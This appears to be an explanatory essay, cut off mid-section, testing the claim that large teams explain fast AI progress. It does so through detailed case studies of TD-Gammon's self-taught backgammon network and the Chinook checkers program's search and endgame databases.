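# Superhuman results in games and science by small teams on modest budgets

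## The claim that large teams explain fast progress, and how to test it

Computer programs now beat the best human players at checkers, chess, Go and several kinds of poker. They also outperform earlier methods in parts of mathematics, biology and weather forecasting. Large company laboratories built some of these programs, while university groups of a few people or single developers built others, and the costs differ enormously. Facebook AI (2019) estimated that the computing behind Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker, would cost less than $150 to rent, while other recent milestone programs had needed millions of dollars' worth.

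That gap is hard to reconcile with the common "big-team" explanation, which holds that AI passed human level quickly in a field because a large, well-funded team started working where few people had before. The standard example is Go. For decades, hobbyists and small research groups wrote the programs, which stayed at amateur strength. Then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo, which in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

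Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the explanation in September 2021, in a written discussion that he, Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky published as a transcript. They were discussing whether general AI will arrive gradually or in a jump. Yudkowsky, who expects a jump, had offered AlphaGo as a precedent, and Christiano replied that so much progress was possible because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go".

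A few days earlier, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the two had discussed the mechanism. If playing strength rises fairly regularly with research spending, then a sudden increase in spending, as when Go went "from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind", produces a sudden increase in strength. Progress then looks like a jump when plotted against time, but is smooth when plotted against spending. Christiano added that it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little.

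Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had made much the same case with numbers in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), just before the Lee Sedol match. He counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, more than on any earlier Go program that he knew of. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. On a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Brundage concluded that one should adjust for hardware, data and effort before treating AlphaGo as a sudden advance in ideas. But he also reported that one or two researchers at Facebook, though using up to 64 graphics processors, had improved their own Go program by two or three amateur ranks in a few months, so a very small team was already making fast progress.

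Chess and Go programs were slow to progress from beginner level to beyond the best humans. Chess took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and Go took more than 30, according to the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Only the last stretch was fast enough to need explaining, and even there the speed depends on which moment one picks. Brundage noted that Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend line in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year off. The margin that DeepMind went on to build was well ahead of the trend. Christiano first put that lead at five or six years of normal progress, then recalculated it as about ten. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make Go look predictable, but Christiano answered that the graph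 dated from 2014.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that large teams explain fast progress can mean that a large team is necessary for fast progress, sufficient for it, or its usual cause.

If fast progress requires a large team, then AI never passes human level quickly in a field until a large team works on it. One clear counterexample refutes this. If two people on a modest budget took a game-playing program from amateur strength to beyond the best professionals in a few years, the claim is false, no matter how many other games big laboratories mastered.

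If a large team is sufficient for fast progress, then AI will soon pass human level in any neglected field that gets enough people and money. Small-team successes don't test this claim. A large team that entered a neglected field and stalled would be evidence against it. Christiano mentioned translation and self-driving cars as fields with "a long slog" and no big jumps, but many companies had been investing in both for years, so neither is a good test.

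The claim that large teams usually explain fast progress is about frequency, so a single case is only weak evidence for or against it. Testing it would require listing every field in which AI quickly passed human level, regardless of who did the work, and then judging what made progress fast in each one. A list of small-team successes can't test the claim, however long it is, because the cases were chosen for having small teams.

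Christiano's position is nearest to the usual-cause version. He said that fast progress turns up "most often" where there has not been much attention, and that "you see big jumps in areas where few people work". Both statements are about how little work had gone into a field beforehand, not the size of the group that came next. One programmer with a good idea, working on a game that nobody else had tried, would fit both. So a small team's success counts against the need for a large team, but it counts against the point about neglect only if the field was already crowded. For each case, it helps to know how many people had tried before, and how hard.

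### What "small" can mean

A counterexample to the necessity claim has to be small, and projects can be small in at least four ways.

The number of people is the simplest measure, but it depends on whether you count colleagues who tested the program or maintained the machines.

The compute of the final training run is the processing used in the run that produced the finished program. It is measured in core-hours for ordinary processors and GPU-hours for graphics processors. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour, and a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. A server with 64 cores provides 1,536 core-hours in a day.

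Project cost is everything spent to get the result, including salaries, experiments and failed attempts. It can be far larger than the cost of the final run, and outsiders can rarely determine it exactly. For AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that the final run would have cost $35 million at the prices Google charged the public for its chips. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that, around $3 million, and that earlier experiments brought the total to roughly $10 million. These figures cover only computing, so the researchers' pay would be an additional cost.

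For today's AI companies, there is somewhat better evidence on how much computing spending the final run leaves out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. These shares imply that total research computing spending was roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in a two-person university project. If a final run costs $150, researchers can afford to repeat it many times while they find out what works, which could make the multiple much higher.

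Inherited resources are the published methods, software, data and hardware that a team used but did not pay to create. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. The same is true of a lone developer who starts from a published paper.

A project can be small by one of these four quantities and large by another, even when the researchers are the same. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Pluribus and, before it, Libratus, a program for two-player poker. According to the university, Libratus took about 15 million core-hours and Pluribus took 12,400, a ratio of roughly 1,200 to one. Both projects had tiny teams, but only Pluribus used little compute. A single 64-core server would have needed more than 26 years to do the work for Libratus. Pluribus was not small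 by every measure, however. The human professionals in its main test shared $50,000, over 300 times the cost of training, and most of its code came from earlier work in Sandholm's laboratory. Its matches ran on Bridges, a supercomputer that also provided storage for the project, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six*.

### How game programs choose moves

Most strong game programs use tree search, which means they look ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. One move by one player is called a ply. A chess player typically has around 30 legal moves, so looking two plies ahead means considering about 900 positions, and six plies means about 729 million. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and uses an evaluation function to estimate how good the position is. A crude one for chess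 compares the total value of each side's pieces, counting a pawn as 1 and a rook as 5, so a player who is a rook ahead scores +5. Much of the progress in game programs has come from better evaluation functions.

People can write an evaluation function by hand, or the program can learn one. In self-play, the program learns from games against itself, starting with random moves and gradually favoring those that led to wins. By Carey's count, AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A human playing continuously, at an hour a game, would take nearly 300 years to finish that many.

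In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position. Poker is a game of imperfect information, in which players can't see everything that matters, such as their opponents' cards. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents soon learn to fold. Good play therefore requires bluffing sometimes, without letting opponents tell which bets are bluffs.

Such a player wants an equilibrium strategy, one from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the average result is (1/3)(1) + (1/3)(−1) + (1/3)(0) = 0, whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees not losing on average in any other two-player zero-sum game (a game where one player's gain is the other's loss), as long as the rules favor neither side or the players take turns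 in the better position.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* uses rock-paper-scissors to show why ordinary tree search fails when information is hidden. If a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will keep to the equilibrium strategy, rock, paper and scissors all have a value of zero, so the program may as well play rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper, and the value of rock would drop to −1. In chess, a good move stays good however often a program plays it, which is why methods from chess and Go did not simply carry over to poker.

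### What it takes to call a program superhuman

A superhuman program is one that plays better than the best human players, as shown by match results or an equally strong measure. Facebook AI describes the common usage a little more loosely, as beating human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. A program might meet only the looser definition if it beats a group of professionals on average but is no better than the strongest of them.

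Players usually measure strength in Elo ratings, which convert a rating difference into an expected score. A player rated d points above another has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half. A 200-point lead gives 0.76, equivalent to about three wins in four games. Human chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record when AI Impacts compiled its figures.

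The same formula shows how little a short match can settle. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64. Ignoring draws, the weaker player would still win a best-of-five match about one time in four. When the games are drawn there is even less to go on. Chinook, a checkers program, drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Chinook officially won, but AI Impacts (2020) concluded only that it was close to the level of the best player. (A proof can do what a match cannot. In 2007 researchers established how to play checkers so as to be sure of at least a draw from the starting position.)

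Luck affects results far more in poker than in chess or checkers. Facebook AI notes that top professionals commonly lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck. A win rate therefore means little without its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. A lead smaller than its standard error is very weak evidence that one player is better.

The opponents and the playing conditions matter as much as the number of games. Before facing Lee Sedol, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, three times European champion, 5–0. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. Brundage placed AlphaGo in the low professional range at that point, and the 5–0 result gave little reason to think it could beat the best players in the world.

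The humans also need time to adapt. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, programs beat top players who learned to win after more practice against them. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may have happened because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium strategy, which left weaknesses for people to find. Surprise may partly explain a program's early win. The result is more convincing if the same opponents still lose after days of play with money at stake.

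In the sciences, researchers usually compare a new method with the best earlier one on the same problems, since there is no champion to beat. The amount of testing needed depends on the problem. Anyone can check a mathematical construction, and a single correct one is enough. A weather model has to beat its rival over many forecasts, for much the same reason that a poker program has to play many hands.

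## One researcher and a network that taught itself backgammon: TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote TD-Gammon in the early 1990s, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. By 1993 it was about as strong as the best human players. Tesauro was the sole author of the main papers on it, so it is an early case of one researcher building a program that played at roughly champion level. It is harder to say whether the program was superhuman, because luck plays a large part in backgammon.

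Each player rolls dice to move 15 checkers along a track of 24 points, in the opposite direction to the other player. The first to take all 15 off the board wins. If a checker stands alone on a point (a "blot"), the opponent can hit it and send it back to the start. An ordinary win scores one point. A gammon, in which the loser has not taken off any checkers, scores two, and a rare backgammon scores three. Players can also offer to double the stakes.

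The dice make it hard to search deeply in backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, counted 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400, roughly ten times the figure for chess. A backgammon program therefore depends heavily on its evaluation function. Programmers usually wrote these functions by hand, as the Chinook team did for checkers. For his earlier program, Neurogammon, Tesauro instead played 400 games against himself and trained neural networks to prefer the moves he had chosen. Neurogammon played at a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

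### How the network learned

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, began with a version of the network built with no knowledge of backgammon beyond the rules. The network's input described a position with 198 numbers. Each of the 24 points had four numbers for White's checkers and four for Black's, 192 in all. In each set of four, three numbers marked whether one, two or three checkers stood there, and the fourth counted any beyond three. The remaining six of the 198 numbers recorded whose turn it was and how many checkers were off the board or waiting to re-enter.

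These numbers fed into a small neural network. Up to 40 "hidden" units each took a weighted sum of the inputs and converted it to a value between 0 and 1. Four output units did the same with the hidden units' values to estimate the chances of a White win, a White gammon, a Black win and a Black gammon. The largest network had about 8,000 weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another.

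To choose a move, the program tried every legal move for the roll, ran the network on each resulting position and picked the move with the best expected score. Suppose the network gave White a 50% chance of an ordinary win and a 10% chance of a gammon, and gave Black 35% and 5%. White's expected score, which backgammon players call the equity of the position, would be 0.50 + 2(0.10) − 0.35 − 2(0.05) = 0.25 points.

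Self-play began with random weights. The difficulty is that a game between competent players lasts 50 to 60 moves, and the result doesn't show which of them were good. TD(λ), a method that Richard Sutton published in 1988, deals with this by learning from changes in the network's own predictions. ("TD" stands for temporal difference.) If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and then, one move later, a 60% chance, the first estimate was probably too low. After each move, the method changes every weight by

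α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × [∇Y(t) + λ∇Y(t−1) + λ²∇Y(t−2) + … + λ^(t−1)∇Y(1)]

Y(t) is the prediction at position t. The gradient, ∇Y(t), is how fast that prediction would rise if the weight increased slightly. The learning rate, α, keeps the changes small. λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of each correction reaches earlier positions. At 0 the correction applies only to the latest prediction, and at 1 it gives all the earlier ones equal weight. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

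Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. In a hypothetical game with three positions, the network estimates White's chance of winning as 0.50, then 0.60, then 0.40, and White wins (a result of 1). For one weight, the gradients at the three positions are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30.

| Step | Change in prediction | Weighted sum of gradients | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to 2 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.0020 |
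| Position 2 to 3 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.10 + 0.7(0.20) = 0.24 | −0.0048 |
| Position 3 to result | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.7(0.10) + 0.49(0.20) = 0.468 | +0.0281 |

The weight rises by about 0.025 in total, mostly because White won from a position in which the network had given White only a 40% chance. This also raises the prediction for the first position by about 0.20 × 0.025 = 0.005. (The example ignores how the predictions shift slightly as the weight changes during the game.) Over many thousands of games, the estimates for early positions come to reflect how games from those positions usually end.

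### Training time and the borrowed features

Tesauro trained the networks on an IBM RS/6000 workstation. The smallest ones needed about 50,000 games, which took several hours. The network with 40 hidden units needed 200,000 games, which took two weeks. That is about 336 core-hours, less than 3% of what Pluribus used on much faster processors. Later versions of TD-Gammon used 80 hidden units, and version 2.1, in 1993, trained on 1.5 million games. Tech Monitor reported that the workstation could play some 300,000 games a month, and at that rate version 2.1 would have needed about five months.

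These figures cover only the final training runs. The project's cost also includes Tesauro's salary, which probably far exceeded the cost of computing. Tesauro had been publishing on neural networks for backgammon since 1987, at first with Terrence Sejnowski. Others had already developed TD(λ) and the standard method for training multilayer networks.

The best network given only the raw board as input won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. An untrained network won about 1%, and Tesauro estimated that a human expert would win about 75%. A network trained on expert moves with the same inputs won 59.4%. The self-taught network also finished even with Neurogammon over 10,000 games.

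That result was surprising because Neurogammon had hand-made features, which are extra inputs that a person designs. In backgammon, these might measure the strength of a blockade or the chance that the opponent will hit a blot. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network, its score against Gammontool rose to 71%, and it was still improving slowly when the article went to press. On this one benchmark, the features therefore closed more than half of the gap between the raw-board network and a human expert.

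In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro (1994) rated the version without built-in knowledge a strong intermediate player and the latest version, which had features based on human knowledge of the game, a strong master. The features don't account for the whole difference, because the stronger version also had a larger network, far more training and a two-ply search. But the TD-Gammon that played champions depended partly on human knowledge.

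### Whether TD-Gammon was superhuman

TD-Gammon narrowly lost four series of games against leading players.

| Version | Year | Opponents | Games | Net points | Standard error of the total (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | 7 |
| 2.0 | 1992 | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | 6 |
| 2.1 | 1993 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | 6 |
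| 3.1 | 1998 | Malcolm Davis | 100 | −8 | 33 |

The last column follows from the scoring rules. One player wins at least one point in every game, so if the players are about equal, a typical result is at least one point away from the average. Over n games, the standard error of the total is at least about √n, and gammons and doubled stakes make it larger. In the 1998 series, TD-Gammon lost 32 points in a single game after a mistaken double, which alone is enough to raise the standard error to 33. Without that game, the program would have finished 24 points ahead.

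So these series can't show who was better. The average score in the 40 games against Robertie, for example, is uncertain by at least 0.3 points per game in either direction (two standard errors). Robertie thought version 1.0 was 0.2 to 0.25 points per game worse than a world-class player, a gap too small to detect reliably in 40 games. Detecting an advantage of 0.05 points per game would take at least 1,600 games.

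The result of a short match can be misleading, as an earlier program's win shows. In 1979 Hans Berliner's BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Backgammon*, Berliner credited the win largely to better dice. Robertie later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to the best players, making it weaker than any TD-Gammon version in the table.

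Robertie and Kit Woolsey both studied the program's moves, and their opinions are more informative than the scores. Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. He would have favored it in a long session because it did not get tired or careless, as people do. Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, thought it evaluated complicated positions far better than he did. Both found weaknesses in technical endgame positions, where a person can calculate the odds, and Robertie also noticed small errors in doubling.

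Woolsey based his opinion partly on rollouts, a way of checking individual decisions. In a rollout, as Tesauro and Galperin (1996) describe it in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a program plays a position to the end many times with different dice, making both sides' moves. The average score estimates the position's equity. Rolling out each possible move lets an analyst measure how many points a mistake lost. The dice in the actual game don't affect this assessment, and every decision counts as evidence, so a few dozen games can reveal much more than their final score.

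Rollouts of the 1993 games slightly favored TD-Gammon, which lost 0.163 points per game through errors in moving checkers, while Robertie lost 0.188. In the 1998 series, the program lost 0.050 points per game through such errors and Davis lost 0.183. That difference of 0.133 points per game would give the program about 13 points over 100 games, so chance and one bad double could easily explain its 8-point loss.

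A rollout is only as good as the program that plays it, and a program may share the blind spots of the player it is being used to judge. Tesauro answered that people had found rollouts reliable in most ordinary positions even when the program was only of intermediate strength. They were less reliable for doubling decisions. Human players trusted them enough to change how they opened. For 30 years, experts with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always placed a checker alone on their 5 point, risking a hit in the hope of building a strong position. Rollouts by TD-Gammon favored moving one of the rearmost checkers instead. A few players tried this in tournaments, and by 1995 nearly everyone did it. (The old move returned for 2-1 in 2006.)

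In 2002 Tesauro concluded that TD-Gammon, with a shallow search, surpassed even the best human players. The rollouts support this for the checker play of version 3.1. Version 2.1 was only 0.025 points per game ahead of Robertie in checker play, so the safer claim is that it was about equal to the best players.

### Why so little computing was enough

The networks' estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, while the best move may be better than the next by much less than that. But the positions that a player has to compare are only one move apart, and they are so similar that the network makes nearly the same error on all of them. A small network can therefore play well before its estimates are accurate. Tesauro gave the example of two moves with true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 and 0.843 chooses the wrong move even though it is very accurate,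 while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 chooses the right move despite much larger errors.

The dice also made learning easier. In a game without chance, a program that always makes the move it rates highest can end up playing the same few kinds of games and learn a strategy that only works against itself. Researchers had run into this problem in checkers and Go. Dice keep producing new positions, so the network trains on a much wider range of them. They also make the chance of winning change gradually, so putting one checker in a slightly worse place usually lowers it only a little. In chess, a small change on the board can turn a win into a loss, which is presumably harder for a network to learn.

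Backgammon games always end, too. Checkers go backward only when an opponent hits them, so even two random players finish within several thousand moves. In a game where pieces can move back and forth forever, an untrained network might never get a result to learn from.

Simple rules also work well in backgammon. A linear evaluation function, which gives each item on the board a fixed value and adds up the values, can represent the rules that single checkers (blots) are bad and that holding a point with two or more checkers is good. The network learned rules of this kind in its first few thousand games, and they were enough for it to play better than a typical human beginner. It learned the exceptions later. For example, holding the 7 point helps to block the opponent early in the game but is a liability once the player's other checkers are home.

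Tesauro also roughly estimated how many games the training should take. Each game provides one or two bits of information about who won and whether it was a gammon. Several thousand weights, at 4 to 8 bits each, contain tens of thousands of bits, so the network should need tens of thousands of games. The 40-unit network needed 200,000, which one workstation could still handle.

### Whether the method or the game did the work

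If backgammon suits self-play this well, the learning method may have mattered less than it seemed. Pollack and Blair (1998) made this argument in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* and tested it by replacing TD(λ) with hill-climbing, one of the crudest learning methods.

They started with a network of 20 hidden units and set all its 3,980 weights to zero. In each round, they made a copy with slight random changes and played it against the original, in pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed. If the copy won at least three games out of four, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's. Replacing the original had worked badly, since a weaker copy could win by luck. They later raised the requirement to five games out of six, and then to seven out of eight.

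After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had made public. Pollack and Blair's best networks won about 45%. But the method was sensitive to its settings. When they ran it ten more times on the same schedule, only one of the networks was competitive. When they instead made the test harder only once the copies were winning often enough, all ten were competitive.

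Pollack and Blair thought that their method worked because the lead in backgammon changes so often. Using positions from their own network's games, they found that the leader's chance of winning usually stayed below about 85% as long as the two sides could still hit each other. Nearly every move therefore has consequences that a network can learn from. In many other games, an early blunder decides the result, and a network learns nothing from the remaining moves. Backgammon also has no draws, so a network can't learn to play safely for a draw against itself. Pollack and Blair believed that their networks were about as good as Tesauro's from 1992, and concluded that TD learning had helped but wasn't essential.

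In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) replied by running the 1992 networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each. The network with 20 hidden units, the closest match to Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7%, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. Tesauro calculated that the difference between 56% and 40–45% was equivalent to about 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

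Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment, and his network won no more than 41% of its games against Pubeval. Its weights stayed so small that the whole network behaved like a linear function. Pubeval consists of two linear functions, one for most positions and one for the final race, so a network that had learned when the simple rules don't apply should have been able to beat it.

Tesauro's benchmarks show that his 1992 networks were clearly stronger than the hill-climbing network. But the hill-climbing network still went from nothing to 40%, and the best explanation is the nature of the game. Backgammon seems to have let even a crude method reach decent play, and TD(λ) seems to have taken Tesauro's networks further. Other kinds of evolution could also get further than hill climbing. *GP-Gammon* (2005) evolved backgammon-playing programs, the best of which won 58% of 1,000 games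 against Pubeval, a score between those of Tesauro's 20-unit and 40-unit networks.

### Copies in backgammon and a first attempt at Go

Other developers soon repeated Tesauro's success. Boyan's *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies* (1992) confirmed the early results in a summer project for a master's degree. The commercial programs JellyFish (1994) and Snowie (1998) used the same approach, and Jay Scott described the top programs of this kind as world-class in *The neural net backgammon programs* (2001). Woolsey told Scott that JellyFish was better than TD-Gammon at all-out attacks and worse at long blocking battles. According to Chess Programming Wiki, GNU Backgammon, a free neural-network program, won the backgammon event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad and came second in 2015.

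Pollack and Blair noted that IBM treated TD-Gammon's weights as a trade secret, so these developers had to train their own networks. They had Tesauro's published method but not IBM's resources, so IBM's backing is unlikely to explain TD-Gammon's success. Tesauro's programs went from Neurogammon's intermediate play to near-parity with Robertie in only four years. This is strong evidence that fast progress to about the level of the best humans doesn't require a large team. It is much weaker evidence against Christiano's point that big jumps happen in neglected fields, since Berliner's BKG was the only major research program before Tesauro's.

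The method did not carry over easily to other games. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1993), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, first tried a fairly direct copy of it on a 9x9 board, much smaller than the standard 19x19. Go has no dice, so they had to add randomness to the choice of moves. Their network needed 659,000 games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak free program.

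They did much better after building some facts about Go into the network. A pattern of stones means much the same thing in most parts of the board, so they used the same weights everywhere, with adjustments near the edge. They also had the network predict who would own each of the 81 points at the end of the game, which gave it far more feedback than a single final score. With this design, a self-taught network narrowly surpassed Wally after 3,000 games, whereas the earlier design had needed about 220 times as many. Another network practiced against Wally and then against Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. It learned to beat Many Faces set to a low playing level, also in 3,000 games.

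That was still far short of TD-Gammon's achievement, because the Go programs of the time were barely better than human beginners. Pollack and Blair observed in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996) that TD learning had not produced a comparable breakthrough in any other game. In *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games* (2006), Matthews still reported "little success" in chess and Go. The programs that eventually mastered Go through self-play, including KataGo, also used tree search to choose their training moves, whereas TD-Gammon had learned by playing the move its network rated highest.

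## A university group and forty years of Marion Tinsley's dominance: Chinook

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Canada, started the checkers program Chinook with a few colleagues in 1989. Five years later, Chinook held the world title for humans and machines. Unlike TD-Gammon, it relied on deep search, hand-written rules and large tables of solved endings.

Chinook had to beat Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who first became world champion in 1955. In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counted seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, two of them to Chinook. Other counts range from five to nine. Most opponents played only for a draw, and Tinsley once retired for 12 years because there was so little competition.

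Schaeffer's team was small. Norman Treloar, a checkers expert, designed the program's knowledge of the game, Robert Lake built the endgame databases, and Paul Lu made the processors work together. Martin Bryant, an English programmer, later supplied most of the openings. *Chinook*, Propp's eyewitness account of the 1994 title match, puts the joint effort of Schaeffer, Lake, Lu and Bryant at tens of thousands of hours. That is at least ten years of full-time work for one person, so the project was not cheap if labor is included.

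### Why so few people worked on checkers

Researchers had largely abandoned checkers because of a single game in 1962. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that adjusted its own evaluation function as it played, and it beat Robert Nealy, a blind Connecticut player who advertised himself as a master. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) reports that Nealy had never ranked higher than the class below master and lost through a trivial mistake. A year later, he beat the program in a match without losing a game. In 1965, the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing each other for the world championship.

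Samuel knew the program's limits, but the press reported that computers had mastered checkers. A popular book about the brain still called an improved version "virtually unbeatable" in 1979. AI researchers moved to chess. The main exception was a group at Duke University, whose program beat a grandmaster in one game in 1977 but lost the match. The group accepted a $5,000 challenge to play Tinsley, then withdrew. Propp reports that the myth was still hurting Schaeffer in the 1990s, because reviewers of his grant proposals often believed that Samuel had solved the problem.

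Chinook therefore fits Christiano's remark that big jumps come where few people work. Checkers was neglected, but Schaeffer had worked on computer chess, a much busier field, and expected its search methods to work even better in a simpler game.

### How Chinook searched

Chinook used alpha-beta search, a form of tree search that skips any line that cannot change the decision. It scored positions in hundredths of a checker, with positive numbers favoring Chinook. Suppose it has three possible moves, each with three possible replies, and examines them in order:

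| Chinook's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| B | −10 | skipped | skipped | at most −10 |
| C | 8 | 3 | skipped | at most 3 |

The opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, so move A is worth 5. The first reply to B scores −10, and the other replies could only make B worse for Chinook, so the search drops B. It drops C after the second reply for the same reason. The search has evaluated six positions instead of nine and still found the best move.

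The saving depends on examining good moves early. If the skipped positions had scores of 4 and 7 under move B and 6 under move C, a search that examined the moves in the order B, C, A would have to evaluate all nine positions.

With b moves per turn, a search of d plies reaches about b^d positions. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) explain in *Checkers Is Solved* that alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2) of them in the best case. With eight moves per turn and ten plies, that reduces roughly a billion positions to about 33,000. The same computing power can therefore search up to twice as deep. Checkers also forces a player to capture when possible, which often leaves only one legal move.

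In tournament play, Chinook searched at least 19 plies ahead on average and often followed interesting lines to 30 or more. At the end of a line, its evaluation function added up 25 weighted features of the position, with separate weights for four phases of the game. The team worked out the features and weights in long discussions with a checkers expert. They also tried setting the weights automatically, using neural networks and other methods, but hand tuning worked better. Tesauro had found the reverse in backgammon.

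The team tuned Chinook by hand, finding its mistakes one by one. About half of the serious misjudgments it found came from one tactic, in which a player gives up a checker and then jumps two. A complete set of rules for recognizing this tactic would have had to cover 28 of the board's 32 usable squares, so the team worked out eight million simplified cases in advance and stored the answers in a one-megabyte table. The table and a few simpler patterns removed about three-quarters of the major evaluation errors.

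### Solving the endgame backwards

Chinook did not need to estimate the value of a position with only a few pieces left, because it could look up the result. The team computed these results by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. Lake, Schaeffer and Lu, in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, describe a procedure that amounts to four steps:

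1. Mark a position as a loss if the player to move has no pieces or no legal move. Mark all the others as unknown.
2. Change an unknown position to a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Change it to a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then mark everything still unknown as a draw.

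Suppose the player to move in position P has no legal move. P is then a loss. Position Q has a move leading to P, so Q is a win. Every move from R leads to Q, so R is a loss. From S a player can only move to T, and from T only back to S, so neither is ever marked a win or a loss, and both are draws.

Captures make the work easier. A capture leaves fewer pieces on the board, so a program that has solved all the smaller endings can look up the result at once. That is why the team started with one piece and added one at a time. The number of positions grew quickly:

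| Pieces on the board | Positions | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | |
| 2 | 6,972 | 58 |
| 3 | 261,224 | 37 |
| 4 | 7.1 million | 27 |
| 5 | 149 million | 21 |
| 6 | 2.5 billion | 17 |
| 7 | 34.8 billion | 14 |
| 8 | 406 billion | 12 |
| 9 | 4.0 trillion | 10 |
| 10 | 34.8 trillion | 9 |

Solving all the eight-piece positions at once would have taken over 100 gigabytes of memory, far more than the team's computers had. But checkers only move forward until they become kings, so the team could solve the positions with the most advanced checkers first and use those results for the rest. They split the work into batches of about ten million positions, each small enough for an ordinary workstation to handle.

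During term, 25 to 30 workstations in the department did the database work in the background, many of them on professors' desks. Up to 90 ran between terms, and the team also had time on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The database work made up about three-quarters of the department's network traffic.

The team aimed to compute about 150 billion positions for the 1994 match. At the term-time rate of 300 million a day, that would take 500 days and at least 300,000 machine-hours, roughly 900 times as many as Tesauro's 40-unit network needed. Chinook therefore used a lot of computing for a project with so few people, though the team borrowed most of the machines.

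Chinook's endgame databases let it work out the result of most games within the first ten moves. If the result was a draw, it picked the drawing moves that seemed hardest for the opponent to answer. In April 1994 it beat Oldbury, the official world champion, by three wins to none with nine draws. In each of the three games it won, Chinook had earlier announced a draw.

### The 1992 match in London

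In 1990 Chinook finished second to Tinsley in the U.S. championship, which earned it a match for the world title. That December it played an exhibition match against Tinsley, losing one game and drawing 13. When Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move in the game it lost, Tinsley immediately said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find the problem with the move.

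The American and English checkers federations refused to let a machine play for the human title. Tinsley resigned the title and agreed to play Chinook anyway, and the federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

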